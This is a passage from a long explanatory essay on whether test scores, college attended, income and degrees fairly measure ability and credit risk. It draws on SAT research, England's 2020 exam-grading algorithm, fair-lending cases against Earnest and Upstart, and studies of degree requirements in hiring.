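- *Convergent validity*: does it agree with other good measures of the same thing?
- *Discriminant validity*: does it also pick up something it shouldn't?
- *Predictive validity*: does it predict the outcomes that ought to go with the construct?

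The answer depends on what the test is meant to measure. An algebra question has good content validity for readiness for college mathematics but poor content validity for inborn talent, because a pupil who was never taught algebra can't show her talent by answering it. The SAT's creator, the psychologist Carl Brigham, eventually concluded that scores combine talent with family resources, school quality and much else, according to *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?*, an essay on Dartmouth College's return to testing. Most of the test's defenders now say it measures academic preparation.

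### What goes into a writing score

Even a narrow skill has parts, and family background can affect each part differently. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, studied a large collection of persuasive essays by American middle- and high-school pupils, which human graders had marked from 1 to 6. Pupils from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher on average. To find out how much of this came from their arguments and how much from their wording, Kunievsky and Pertusi took three steps:

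1. They trained one model to predict the graders' marks for better-off pupils, and another for poorer pupils.
2. They had a language model rewrite each essay several times, changing the words and sentence structure but keeping the argument and evidence.
3. They used the scoring models to mark the rewritten essays. Differences between versions of the same essay show the effect of wording, and differences that remain between essays after the rewriting show the effect of the argument.

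Content accounts for 69% of the gap (about 0.46 points) and style for 26% (about 0.17 points). The other 5% comes from differences in how graders marked the two groups. Style's share rises from around 25% in sixth grade to over 40% in eleventh grade, just before pupils apply to college.

If a test is meant to measure writing, style belongs in the score. If a college wants to know how well someone reasons, the 0.17 points due to style are an error in favour of richer applicants. The 0.46 points due to content don't measure inborn talent, since schools teach pupils how to build an argument. The split is approximate because it assumes that the language model's rewriting left the arguments unchanged. If the model also strengthened weak arguments, content accounts for more of the gap than estimated.

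### How much of the SAT is family background?

In the high school class of 2023, the average SAT score was 1082 for white test-takers and 908 for Black test-takers, according to the College Board, which publishes the test. Students from low-income families also score lower on average and are less likely to take the test. These gaps don't show whether the test is biased, because unequal schools would produce unequal scores even on an unbiased test.

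A factor can predict college grades without reflecting merit. The economist Jesse Rothstein points out that the value of a parent's car or a student's knowledge of lacrosse would predict grades, because both go with family income and richer students tend to do better in college. *College performance predictions and the SAT* (Rothstein 2004) uses University of California (UC) data from the 1990s to test how much of the SAT's predictive power arises in this way.

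The test compares two formulas for predicting first-year college grades. The first uses only the SAT score and high school grades, and the second adds information about students' backgrounds. If the SAT score was partly standing in for background, its weight should fall in the second formula. The table shows how the weights changed in three data sets, calculated from coefficients collected in *University of California admissions and the SAT* (Rothstein 2026).

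| Students | Information added | SAT weight | High school grades weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC, 1990s | Race, make-up of the high school | −20% | +4% |
| UC, 2015 | Parents' education and income, high school's test scores, campus, subject | −11% | +55% |
| Ivy-Plus, 2017–2023 | Race, gender, income, high school, other admissions factors | −41% | +46% |

Rothstein prefers to report the SAT's weight relative to that of grades, which falls by 23%, 42% and about 60%. These declines are larger than those in the SAT's weight alone because the weight on grades also rises. One likely reason for that rise is that a 3.8 average means different things at different schools, so grades become more informative once the formula takes the school into account.

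The SAT keeps between three fifths and nine tenths of its weight once background is accounted for, so background explains some of its predictive power but probably not most of it. The remaining weight may include advantages that the data don't include, such as private tutoring. Rothstein went further in November 2026, when he told UC's governing board, the Regents, that "the SAT derives its predictive power by measuring student background", according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026).

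The part of the SAT's predictive power that disappears after adjusting for school may also reflect real skill. If a rich school teaches more algebra, its pupils will get better SAT scores and college grades because they know more algebra. Adjusting for the school removes the effect of that knowledge along with any effect of money alone. The calculation can therefore show that SAT scores carry information about background, but not whether that information is irrelevant to college work.

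### Does the same score lead to the same grades?

In the previous section's example, members of the group with worse schools could later do better than others with the same score, do slightly worse, or do better once they had caught up. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (2025), Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues tested for the first two patterns among 14,620 students who started at several of these colleges between 2017 and 2023.

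Students with a perfect 1600 on the SAT got first-year college grades about 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students from similar backgrounds who scored 1200, a gap of close to one standard deviation. High school grades predicted a much smaller difference, less than 0.1 points between students with a 4.0 average and those with a 3.2.

Students from less advantaged high schools did about as well as other students with the same test score. Among students who scored 1400, Black, Hispanic and Native American students got first-year grades about 0.11 points lower than the others. This is consistent with worse schooling having lowered skill as well as scores. If the SAT had understated these students' preparation, they would have earned higher grades than predicted. Friedman told the Regents that score gaps reflect unequal schools and surroundings, and "are not biases in the test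 itself".

The finding is good evidence about readiness for the first year at a very selective college, but it doesn't extend far beyond that:

- Friedman and colleagues counted a high school as advantaged if it was among the least disadvantaged fifth in the country, and as less advantaged otherwise. The comparison is between that fifth and everyone else, so it says little about the poorest schools.
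- First-year grades show how students coped on arrival. They don't show how students from weak schools would do after several years of good teaching, which is the third pattern.
- The data include only students whom the colleges admitted and who enrolled. Height is a weak predictor of success among professional basketball players, as Rothstein notes, because the short ones had to be exceptional to get there. Selection can similarly hide how much a score or grade matters among all applicants.

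SAT scores also leave most of the variation in first-year college grades unexplained. Scores alone, with adjustments for college and year, accounted for 19% of it, and high school grades alone accounted for 5%.

In Chicago's public schools, high school grades predicted college graduation much better than ACT scores did, according to research that Friedman and colleagues cite. Higher Ed Dive reports that researchers at the City University of New York also found grades to be the more helpful predictor there. Friedman and colleagues suggest that tests do best at selective colleges because so many applicants there have grades near the maximum. Grades also partly reflect whether a pupil attended class, which may matter more for finishing a degree than for earning high grades at a selective college.

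### California's experiment

Before UC stopped using the tests, a faculty task force found in a report for the UC Academic Senate (2020) that test scores had come to predict first-year grades better than high school grades did, and graduation about equally well. Test scores and high school grades together never explained more than 26% of the variation in students' results. Scores explained more of the variation among low-income students and underrepresented minorities than among others, although a test can predict well within each group and still understate one group's performance.

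Underrepresented minorities made up about 59% of California's high school graduates but 37% of the Californians UC admitted. The task force found that about three quarters of that gap arose before admission, mainly because many pupils had not completed UC's required courses with a C or better. The other quarter came from UC's admissions decisions, and test scores caused an unknown part of it. Removing the test could therefore close only a small part of the gap.

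The task force recommended keeping the existing tests until UC had developed its own. Critics replied in an analysis for PACE (2020), a California education research centre, that this would waste a decade. In May 2020, the Regents voted unanimously to drop the tests, citing concerns about bias against students of colour and poorer students, according to the Miami Herald.

The results since then support parts of both arguments. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of underrepresented minorities among admitted students rose from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley. The task force had feared that first-year grades and retention would fall, but Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* that average first-year grades have risen since 2021. Students who entered in 2024 were also more likely to return for a second year than those who entered in 2018 or 2019.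 But about 3,000 current and former professors have signed letters asking for the tests back, saying that more students now arrive with weak mathematics and writing skills.

Rothstein replies that preparation has declined nationwide. The average eighth-grader's mathematics score today would have been around the 35th percentile in 2013. He is right that UC's admissions policy can't have caused the national decline, but it could still have made the decline worse on UC's campuses. Higher grades don't rule this out, since professors may be grading more generously. The pandemic began in the same year as the policy, so their effects are hard to separate. The Academic Senate will recommend by June 2027 whether to bring the tests back.

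### Which colleges require tests again?

During the pandemic, most selective colleges became *test-optional*, letting applicants choose whether to send scores. All eight Ivy League universities have since restored a requirement or set a date for doing so. MIT restored its requirement first, in 2022, after its research showed that without scores it could not reliably predict who would do well. Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Caltech also require scores again, according to The College Investor, a personal finance site.

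The last Ivy League universities to decide gave similar reasons. Princeton will require scores from the admissions cycle that begins in fall 2027, according to The Washington Times (2025). It had found that students who submitted scores did better academically than those who didn't. In May 2026, Yale stopped letting applicants send results from other exams instead. In June, Columbia University's *Update on Columbia College and Columbia Engineering Testing Policy* (2026) announced a requirement from the 2027–28 admissions cycle, after a faculty review found scores "a useful indicator of potential student success".

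Dartmouth, Yale and MIT also argue that scores help them find talented students at underfunded high schools, according to EdSurge's *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions*. At Dartmouth, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine estimated that high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college raised their chances of admission by a factor of 2.4 when they reported their scores. Some had withheld scores that would have helped them. Rothstein objects that the study leaves out disadvantaged applicants who got in because they could withhold a low score. His rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that Dartmouth's test-optional policy helped disadvantaged applicants overall, but he had to guess how many had low scores.

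Most colleges still do not require test scores. More than 2,000 are test-optional or ignore scores entirely, according to FairTest, a group that campaigns against heavy reliance on testing. The University of Vermont made its test-optional policy permanent in 2025 after finding little difference in grades between students with and without scores on record. Friedman told Higher Ed Dive that each university should follow its own data and that he sees no reason to require tests where they add nothing.

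### A teenage test score and adult pay

Employers rarely see job applicants' school test scores, but those scores predict pay. In 1996, the economists Derek Neal and William Johnson used a national survey whose participants took the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the US military's test of reading and mathematics, in 1980. They selected participants who were 18 or younger at the time and compared their wages about ten years later.

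Neal and Johnson found that Black men earned over a fifth less per hour than white men of the same age. The gap was about 7% among men with the same test score, and it disappeared among women with the same score. Almost everyone took the test before starting a career, so employers' treatment of them as adults can't have lowered their scores. Neal and Johnson concluded that most of the wage gap came from differences in skills that people had developed by their late teens.

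In "The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences" (1996), Derek Neal and William Johnson found that people of nearly the same age scored higher on a test if they had spent longer in school, and that family background and school quality accounted for part of the racial gap in scores. They did not treat the score as a measure of native ability. The participants were born between 1962 and 1964, so the Black Southerners among them started school while the South was still desegregating, and nearly all had parents who had attended segregated schools. Those schools could have affected the participants' wages through their test scores.

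Kevin Lang and Michael Manove replied in 2011 that a fair comparison must also hold education constant, because Black people in the survey went further in education than white people with the same test score. Extra education normally raises pay, so a Black man with more schooling than a white man with the same score should earn more. Suppose he has one more year of college, which raises pay by 7%, but earns 7% less than the white man. He then earns about 14% less than a white man with the same score and the same schooling. When Lang and Manove compared people with the same score and education, a substantial pay gap reappeared. They tested whether Black students' worse schools explained the gap and rejected that explanation.

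Neal and Johnson had left education out deliberately, because people choose how long to study partly in response to how they expect employers to treat them. Under Lang and Manove's own theory, if employers find it harder to judge Black applicants' skills, Black students have more reason to get a degree that proves them. The size of the gap that remains therefore depends on whether the extra education counts as a qualification that employers should reward or a burden that discrimination imposes. In both papers, skills that people acquired before they started work still play a large role.

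### England's 2020 exam grades

An SAT score at least comes from the applicant's own answers, whereas the grades that pupils in England got in 2020 depended heavily on how others had done at the same school.

On 18 March, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19, including A levels, the exams at 18 that decide most university places. Pupils were to get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, a report by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Each school sent in a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual expected some schools to be more generous than others, so exam boards adjusted the grades with a statistical model. The model used national grade distributions, each school's past results and its pupils' results in earlier exams,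 according to The Exams Office (2020).

For a large enough class, the model predicted the share of pupils who should get each grade:

predicted share = school's past share + r × (share expected for this year's pupils − share expected for past pupils)

The two expected shares were based on each set of pupils' earlier exam results, and r was the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record. The exam board then assigned grades in order of the school's ranking and adjusted the grade boundaries nationally. The formula did not use the teachers' grades, and it counted a pupil's own earlier results only as part of the class's average.

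Two hypothetical schools each have 25 history pupils. In both, this year's pupils have slightly better earlier results than past pupils did, which raises the expected share of A\* grades (the highest) by 1 percentage point.

| | School X | School Y |
|---|---|---|
| Past share of A\* grades | 0% | 23% |
| Adjustment for this year's pupils | +1 point | +1 point |
| Predicted share of A\* grades | 1% | 24% |
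| Number of A\* grades in a class of 25 | 0 | 6 |

The sixth-best pupil at school Y automatically gets an A\*, but the best pupil at school X can't get one, even if her teachers were sure she deserved it and her earlier results were better than those of everyone at school Y. Ofqual also decided the model would ignore trends in schools' results, because it thought using them risked unfairness. A school that had been improving quickly would therefore get grades typical of its weaker years.

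When the A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' grades. The clearest losers were strong pupils at schools with weak past results. Private schools gained most. Their share of entries with an A or A\* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with about 2 points at state comprehensive schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, according to Ofqual's figures at the time. A main reason was that private schools have more small classes, for which the model was unreliable. Pupils in classes of five or fewer therefore got their teachers' grades, which were generally more generous, and classes of up to about 15 got a mixture of the teachers' and the model's grades.

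Ofqual had good reason to adjust teachers' grades. They would have given an A or A\* to well over a third of A-level entries, compared with about a quarter in 2019, and pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out. A school's results tend to be similar from year to year, so its past results are a sensible guide to how a class will do as a whole. But they give little indication of which pupils will be exceptions, and teachers had no way to correct the model's grade for a pupil they knew was an exception.

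Pupils protested, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August. The authorities in England decided on 17 August to award the teachers' grades, but pupils kept the model's grade if it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). A lender that uses a college's default rate makes the same kind of inference as Ofqual's model, though the lender usually also has the applicant's own credit record.

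### Which decisions can a score support?

A score is strong evidence of what a person can do at the time of the test. The more a decision depends on this, the more useful the score is.

| Decision | What the selector needs to know | Value of a test score |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a new student in calculus or a preparatory class | What she can do now | High |
| Admitting students to a demanding course that offers no extra help | How they will cope in the first year | Good at very selective colleges; high school grades may be better elsewhere |
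| Choosing who would gain most from several years of good teaching | How fast people learn when they are taught well | Low, unless the selector compares people who had similar schooling |
| Rewarding effort | What people did with the schooling they had | Low, for the same reason |
| Judging one person by her school's average score | How that person differs from her classmates | None |

Small differences in scores matter little for any of these decisions. In Friedman and colleagues' data, an extra 50 points on the SAT predicts first-year grades that are at most 0.09 points higher, while students' grades typically vary by about 0.47 points. A college that rejects everyone below 1400 turns away many applicants with scores of 1350 who would have earned higher grades than some of those it admits.

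A low mathematics score at 17 would have been a much better reason to offer the hypothetical applicant from the first section a preparatory year before university calculus than to refuse her one. By the time she applies for a loan at 38, the score is 21 years old, and the lender can look at her payment record.

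## When do income and college attended measure credit risk?

A lender wants to know whether an applicant can afford the payments and whether she will make them. The hypothetical applicant's income of $46,000 directly affects what she can afford, while her college's default rate measures how other people repaid their loans. Unequal schooling may have affected both figures, but the lender has a much better reason to use her income.

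### Income and the monthly payment

Suppose she wants to refinance $40,000 over ten years at 6% interest. She would pay about $444 a month, or 12% of her monthly salary before tax. By the earlier estimate, she would earn about $4,400 more a year if her school had not been underfunded by 10%, and the same payment would take 11% of her salary. But a lender that treated her as earning $50,400 would be counting on money she doesn't have. If she fell behind, the missed payments would go on her credit record.

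Salary is only a rough guide to what someone can afford. Earnest said it also calculated "free cash flow", which is income after tax, minus rent or mortgage payments, student loan payments and other fixed expenses. Its letter was published with the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review that Democratic senators began in 2020.

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people to measure how closely income and repayment are related. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had been delinquent (at least 90 days late on a payment) in the previous four years, most often on phone, television or energy bills. Each one-percentile increase in a person's income rank in their twenties was associated with a delinquency rate 0.35 percentage points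 lower, so someone at the 70th percentile was about 7 points less likely to be delinquent than someone at the 50th.

Income predicts repayment, but it explains only about 15% of the repayment gap between Black and white borrowers. Income and wealth together explain at most a third. Similar gaps remained even among people who earned more than $300,000 year after year.

Where people grew up also affects whether they repay their debts. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved at different ages, and estimate that childhood surroundings cause at least half of the differences in delinquency between hometowns. Adult income accounts for at most a tenth of that effect. The study can't separate schools from the other features of a place, and its evidence that the same process explains the racial gap is only suggestive. But it indicates that a payment record can partly reflect a disadvantaged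 childhood.

Some lenders have to estimate an income that the borrower doesn't have yet. Climb Credit, which lends for vocational courses, told the senators that it uses a student's expected pay after the course, based on data from schools, outside sources and surveys of past borrowers. This is a group average, but it estimates something the lender needs to know and can't get from the student's own records. Climb had not tested whether this method put any group at a disadvantage, and thought testing would be "unwarranted". The senators disagreed, since students of different races tend to choose different subjects.

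### How much does a college's default rate add?

A default rate can be informative when a lender knows little else about a borrower. An invented example shows how quickly it becomes less informative as the lender learns more.

Suppose a lender is considering former students of two colleges, P and Q, who all earn $46,000 and owe the same amount. Those with stable finances have a 2% chance of defaulting on a new loan. Those with unstable finances, perhaps because their hours vary or they have no savings, have a 22% chance. Half of the borrowers from P have unstable finances, compared with a tenth of those from Q, so the average default rates are 12% for P and 4% for Q.

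The lender can't see who is stable, but it can see payment records. In any year, a stable borrower has a 98% chance of making every payment on time and an unstable one has a 70% chance. Of 500 stable and 500 unstable borrowers from college P, about 471 and 172 will have clean records after three years. Unstable borrowers then make up 27% of those with clean records, and the average chance of default among them is 7.3%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

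| What the lender knows besides income | Chance of default, college P | Chance of default, college Q |
|---|---|---|
| College only | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| College and one clean year | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| College and three clean years | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| College and ten clean years | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| College and ten years, one of them with a missed payment | 10.4% | 3.5% |

After ten years of clean payment records, knowing which college a borrower attended changes the estimate by only 0.6 percentage points. It changes the estimate much more for a new borrower or one with an ambiguous record, like the person with a single bad year. It would also change the estimate more if the college affected repayment in some way that income and payment records don't show.

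Even where the college attended helps predict risk, using it is harsh on low-risk borrowers. A lender with no other information would charge every borrower from college P as if her risk were 12%, though half of them have a risk of 2%. The college is most useful to the lender when the borrower has had the least chance to show that she repays her debts.

In 2007, New York's attorney general described lending by college as "educational redlining," according to the U.S. Senate's review. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, noted that minority students are concentrated at colleges with high default rates. If lenders use those rates to set prices, these students could pay more than equally creditworthy white students elsewhere. In 2014 another federal regulator, the FDIC, found that Sallie Mae Bank and Navient had broken the law against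 credit discrimination by using colleges' default rates to price private student loans.

### Earnest's scorecard

Earnest launched its refinancing loans a year after the FDIC's finding, with a scorecard that included the cohort default rate of the applicant's college until September 2017. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the rate gave each applicant a subscore that counted towards the total. Simple scorecards give the same points for a college's rate whether the applicant has made ten years of payments or none. The rate should add least to the prediction of default in refinancing, because many applicants already have a record of payments on the loans they want to replace.

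Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could overrule the scorecard on both approvals and prices, and had no written rules for doing so. For example, they might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. If Earnest built its later model to copy its refinancing decisions, as the attorney general alleged, the model would have copied these judgements too.

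The attorney general objected to the default rate's unequal effect, the missing tests, and the way Earnest explained its refusals. Staff chose the reasons for a refusal from a menu that sometimes left out some educational inputs, so a rejected applicant might get the wrong reason.

Earnest denied the allegations, but under the 2025 settlement it must pay $2.5 million and:

- stop using school rank and cohort default rates in any model
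- test its models and automatic refusal rules for unfair effects every year, and again after events such as a model update
- use models that it can interpret, and give accurate reasons for refusals
- keep records of each automated decision for four years
- stop automatically refusing non-citizens who don't have a green card
- report to the attorney general on its compliance

The settlement does not ban the use of degree type. Earnest told the senators that it weighted each of 16 degree types by the past unemployment rate of people who held that type of degree. These weights came from other people's experience, but so do most model weights, so that alone is not a reason to object to them. Degree type is still a fact about the applicant, whereas her college's default rate would be the same if she had never borrowed.

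No court examined the allegations, and the settlement contains no figures for how much the default rate cost anyone. Earnest's letter to the senators does give approval rates from after it stopped using the default rate. Between April 2019 and January 2020, Earnest approved 64.2% of refinancing applicants from colleges with many minority students and 73.5% of those from other colleges. It approved 48.0% of applicants from community colleges. Earnest attributed these gaps to applicants' incomes and credit profiles. If so, a sizeable disparity due to individual inputs remained after Earnest removed the group-average one.

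### Upstart and the price of a college name

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model uses more than 1,500 inputs. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested how much one of them, the applicant's college, mattered. It applied for loans as an invented 24-year-old financial analyst in New York with a salary of $50,000, and changed only the college he had attended. According to KPBS's *Graduates Of Historically Black Colleges May Be Paying More For Loans*, he asked for $30,000 over five years.

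A borrower would pay $3,499 more in interest and fees if he had gone to Howard, a historically Black university, than if he had gone to New York University. He would pay at least $1,724 more if he had gone to New Mexico State, where most students are Hispanic, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Advocacy Organization Calls on Congress, Regulators to Crack Down on Consumer Lenders'* (2020).

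The test is good evidence that the college changed the price, because nothing else differed between the applications, and Upstart did not dispute the result to the senators. But the test used one invented person, and the published differences compare only two colleges with NYU. It can't show how much Black borrowers pay on average, or whether the higher price matched a higher risk. Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, called the applicants "contrived" and said that the company tests for bias on millions of real ones.

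Upstart told the senators that its model grouped about 2,900 colleges into bands of about 100 points by their incoming students' average admission-test score. So an applicant's price depended partly on other people's scores, which are weaker evidence about her than her own score would be. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), of the Student Borrower Protection Center, looked up the 53 historically Black colleges with published scores and found only two in the top half of the bands.

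Upstart replied that its college bands had a weaker relationship to race than ordinary credit scores. By its estimate, Black people made up 18% of applicants from the lowest band of colleges and 11% of those from the highest. For credit scores, the figures were 25% and 8%. This is a reasonable point about how strongly each input is related to race, but a credit score at least records what the applicant did, and the comparison doesn't justify judging her by her classmates.

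Upstart's main defence was that its model helped every group. The company had a no-action letter from the CFPB, meaning the agency did not intend to take action against it for discrimination. In return, Upstart had to report how its model compared with a traditional one. In the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (2019), Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group. Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the CFPB noted that it had not replicated them and was not endorsing the company.

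The comparison can't isolate the effect of the college inputs, because the traditional model also lacked Upstart's other unusual data and its machine learning. To measure that effect, Upstart would have had to run the same model with and without the college inputs. Raising both groups' approval rates by the same percentage also widens any existing gap between them. In 2019 approvals rose by 46% for both Black and white applicants. If the traditional model had approved 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a 46% increase would bring those rates to about 58% and 44%, increasing the gap from 10 percentage points to almost 15.

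Upstart's better evidence came from checking for differential prediction. Among borrowers with the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted about as often as others or slightly more often, so the model did not seem to overstate their risk. The check covers only people who got loans, so it can't show whether the model wrongly rejected other applicants.

### The monitor's dispute with Upstart

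In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. Before the testing, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for "minority-serving" colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group.

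The adjustment compares the earnings of each college's graduates with the average for its group, either minority-serving colleges or all others. Suppose that average is $40,000 for minority-serving colleges and $50,000 for the others. If graduates of one minority-serving college earn $44,000, which is 10% above their group's average, the model treats their college like one in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. Howard, where 89% of students are Black, would get this adjustment, but New Mexico State, where 59% are Hispanic, would not.

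Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, found no evidence that any single input predicted risk mainly by standing in for race, though the monitor's method could not rule out that combinations of inputs did. Price differences were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern, but Black applicants' approval rates were low enough, compared with white applicants', to require a search for a better model. Upstart blamed "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News.

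The monitor found an alternative model that would probably have reduced the gap but been slightly less accurate. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy it was acceptable to lose. In an invented example, the existing model scores 80 on a measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty of 2 points either way from the test data, and the alternative scores 79. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79 is within the existing model's range of 78 to 82. Upstart would compare the two models directly. Because both are tested on the same applicants, luck affects them similarly, so the 1-point difference might be accurate to within half a point, which would make the alternative clearly worse.

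Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether two models differ, but the monitor was asking whether the difference matters. A lender with enough data can detect a loss of accuracy that would make almost no difference to its profits. Relman Colfax notes that some lenders tolerate a drop of up to 5% before they rebuild a model, and it is hard to see why they should reject a fairer model over a smaller drop. The uncertainty in a test is not an ideal measure of importance either, because it can shrink just because the lender collects more data. A limit based on money or extra defaults would more directly address whether the difference matters.

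The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point, although Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Relman Colfax warned that if fairer models have to match the original model's score exactly, lenders will rarely if ever adopt them, because developers build the original to score as well as possible on the chosen measure.

### Thin credit files

Even if a lender uses only individual inputs, those inputs may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this with credit records for 50 million people, linked to data on mortgages and household characteristics. To avoid the selective labels problem, they also checked whether people whose mortgage applications had failed later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

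A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, on a measure of how well it separates people who later default from people who don't. In Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lending, the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

Random error doesn't lower a group's average score, but it can still lower its approval rate. Suppose that potential in the earlier example now means creditworthiness, and that groups A and B don't differ in schooling. If the standard deviation of group B's random error is 2.2 times group A's, its variance is 0.97 instead of 0.2.

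A lender that knows this will give group B's scores less weight and assume that its members are closer to average. A person who scores 1 has an expected creditworthiness of 0.8 if they are from group A and 0.45 if they are from group B. If the lender requires an expected creditworthiness of 0.8, members of group A need a score of 1 and members of group B need about 1.78. The lender then approves 15.9% of group A and 9.2% of group B, although the groups are equally creditworthy. A lender willing to approve people who are below average would instead approve a larger share of group B, because a noisier score identifies fewer of the worst risks.

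The noise comes mainly from the information in credit files. Some people have what lenders call a thin file, with few accounts or a short history. Blattner told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that a single default several years ago "may not tell much about the future". Differences in the contents of credit files explained roughly half of the accuracy gap. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap, so this problem differs from those that Kleinberg and colleagues hoped to solve by giving a model information about race.

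Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people became delinquent within four years. The score therefore understates the average risk of Black borrowers. Blattner and Nelson found no such pattern among mortgage applicants, perhaps partly because mortgage applicants tend to have better credit than other people. Bakker and colleagues also found that Black and white 30-year-olds had similar numbers of accounts, about 10 and 11 respectively, so thin credit files may matter less in the whole population than among people seeking a mortgage.

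Both findings can be true, because a score can overstate a group's creditworthiness on average and still predict poorly which of its members will repay. A lender that corrected only the average would also lower the scores of Black borrowers who always pay on time.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in mortgage approval rates would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it already made economic sense to approve. To make scores equally precise, lenders would need more information about each person, such as cash-flow data from bank accounts, because a better algorithm can't do it with the same files.

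## What do hiring systems do with degrees and college names?

Lenders can look up how an applicant repaid earlier debts, but no bureau keeps similar records of job performance, so employers rely heavily on credentials. In a survey of recruiters in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 63% rated a candidate's level of formal education very or extremely valuable. Only years of relevant experience scored higher, at 86%.

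A degree can show an employer what someone learned at college, which economists call *human capital*. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a degree could be useful to employers even if the courses taught nothing relevant, because able and persistent people find it easier to finish one. Economists call this *signalling*.

A degree can fail as a filter for skills or for traits such as persistence. Skills from college help only in jobs that use them, and people also learn skills at work or in the army. Traits are harder to judge from a degree, because finishing one takes money and preparation as well as persistence.

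Suppose a well-funded school and an underfunded one each have 100 pupils, of whom 50 are persistent. At the well-funded school, 80% of the persistent pupils and 20% of the others finish a degree. At the underfunded school, 40% of the persistent pupils and 10% of the others do.

| | Well-funded school | Underfunded school |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent pupils who finish a degree | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
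| Other pupils who finish a degree | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Share of graduates who are persistent | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-graduates who are persistent | 20% | 40% |

A degree is equally good evidence of persistence at both schools, but the lack of a degree is much weaker evidence that someone isn't persistent at the underfunded one. An employer that requires a degree turns away 10 persistent people from the better-funded school and 30 from the underfunded one. It won't see this difference by looking at its own staff, because the graduates it hires from the two schools are equally persistent.

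### Jobs whose holders have no degree

In *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017), Joseph Fuller and Manjari Raman of Harvard Business School measured how often employers ask for degrees that people already doing the job don't have. They reported that 67% of advertisements for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a bachelor's degree, while 16% of working production supervisors had one. They estimated that more than 6 million American jobs were at risk of this "degree inflation".

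Part of the gap may come from changes in the work, since new supervisors may have to use software that older ones learned on the job. But many employers in Fuller and Raman's survey said that experienced workers without degrees did about as well as graduates on measures such as productivity and time to promotion.

Degree requirements affect some groups much more than others. In 2022, about 42% of non-Hispanic white adults aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 28% of Black adults, according to the Census Bureau. If all of them applied for a job that required one, Black applicants would meet the requirement at about two thirds the rate of white applicants.

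Many large companies and state governments have said that they will drop degree requirements. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), from Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, examines whether hiring changed. The number of roles from which employers dropped the requirement each year rose almost fourfold between 2014 and 2023. But these were only about 3.6% of roles, and the share of their new hires without degrees rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.13 percentage points across all hiring, or fewer than one hire in 700.

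About 45% of the companies changed their advertisements without noticeably changing whom they hired. Another 18% hired more people without degrees at first, then went back to their old pattern. The remaining 37% made a lasting change. An advertisement controls only who is formally eligible, so a manager who prefers graduates can keep choosing them.

### The same degree under different names

Employers that do look at degrees may value the same degree differently depending on the applicant's race. For *Discrimination in the Credential Society* (2015), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis sent pairs of fictitious applications, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, to 1,008 jobs on a national website. Some applicants had degrees from Harvard, Stanford or Duke, and others had degrees from less selective universities, such as the University of Massachusetts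 Amherst. The table shows roughly how often employers responded.

| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 18% | 13% |
| Less selective university | 11% | 7% |

A Black applicant with an elite degree got employer responses about as often as a white applicant with a degree from a less selective university. An elite degree raised the response rate by 6 or 7 percentage points for both groups, but Black applicants started from a lower rate. The jobs for which employers contacted Black applicants also paid less on average.

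Employers discriminated directly against Black applicants, whose credentials were comparable to those of white applicants. The experiment can't show whether employers disliked Black applicants or assumed that they had weaker skills than white applicants with the same degree. It also leaves out how few Black students get the chance to attend such universities.

### A screening tool that saw no credentials

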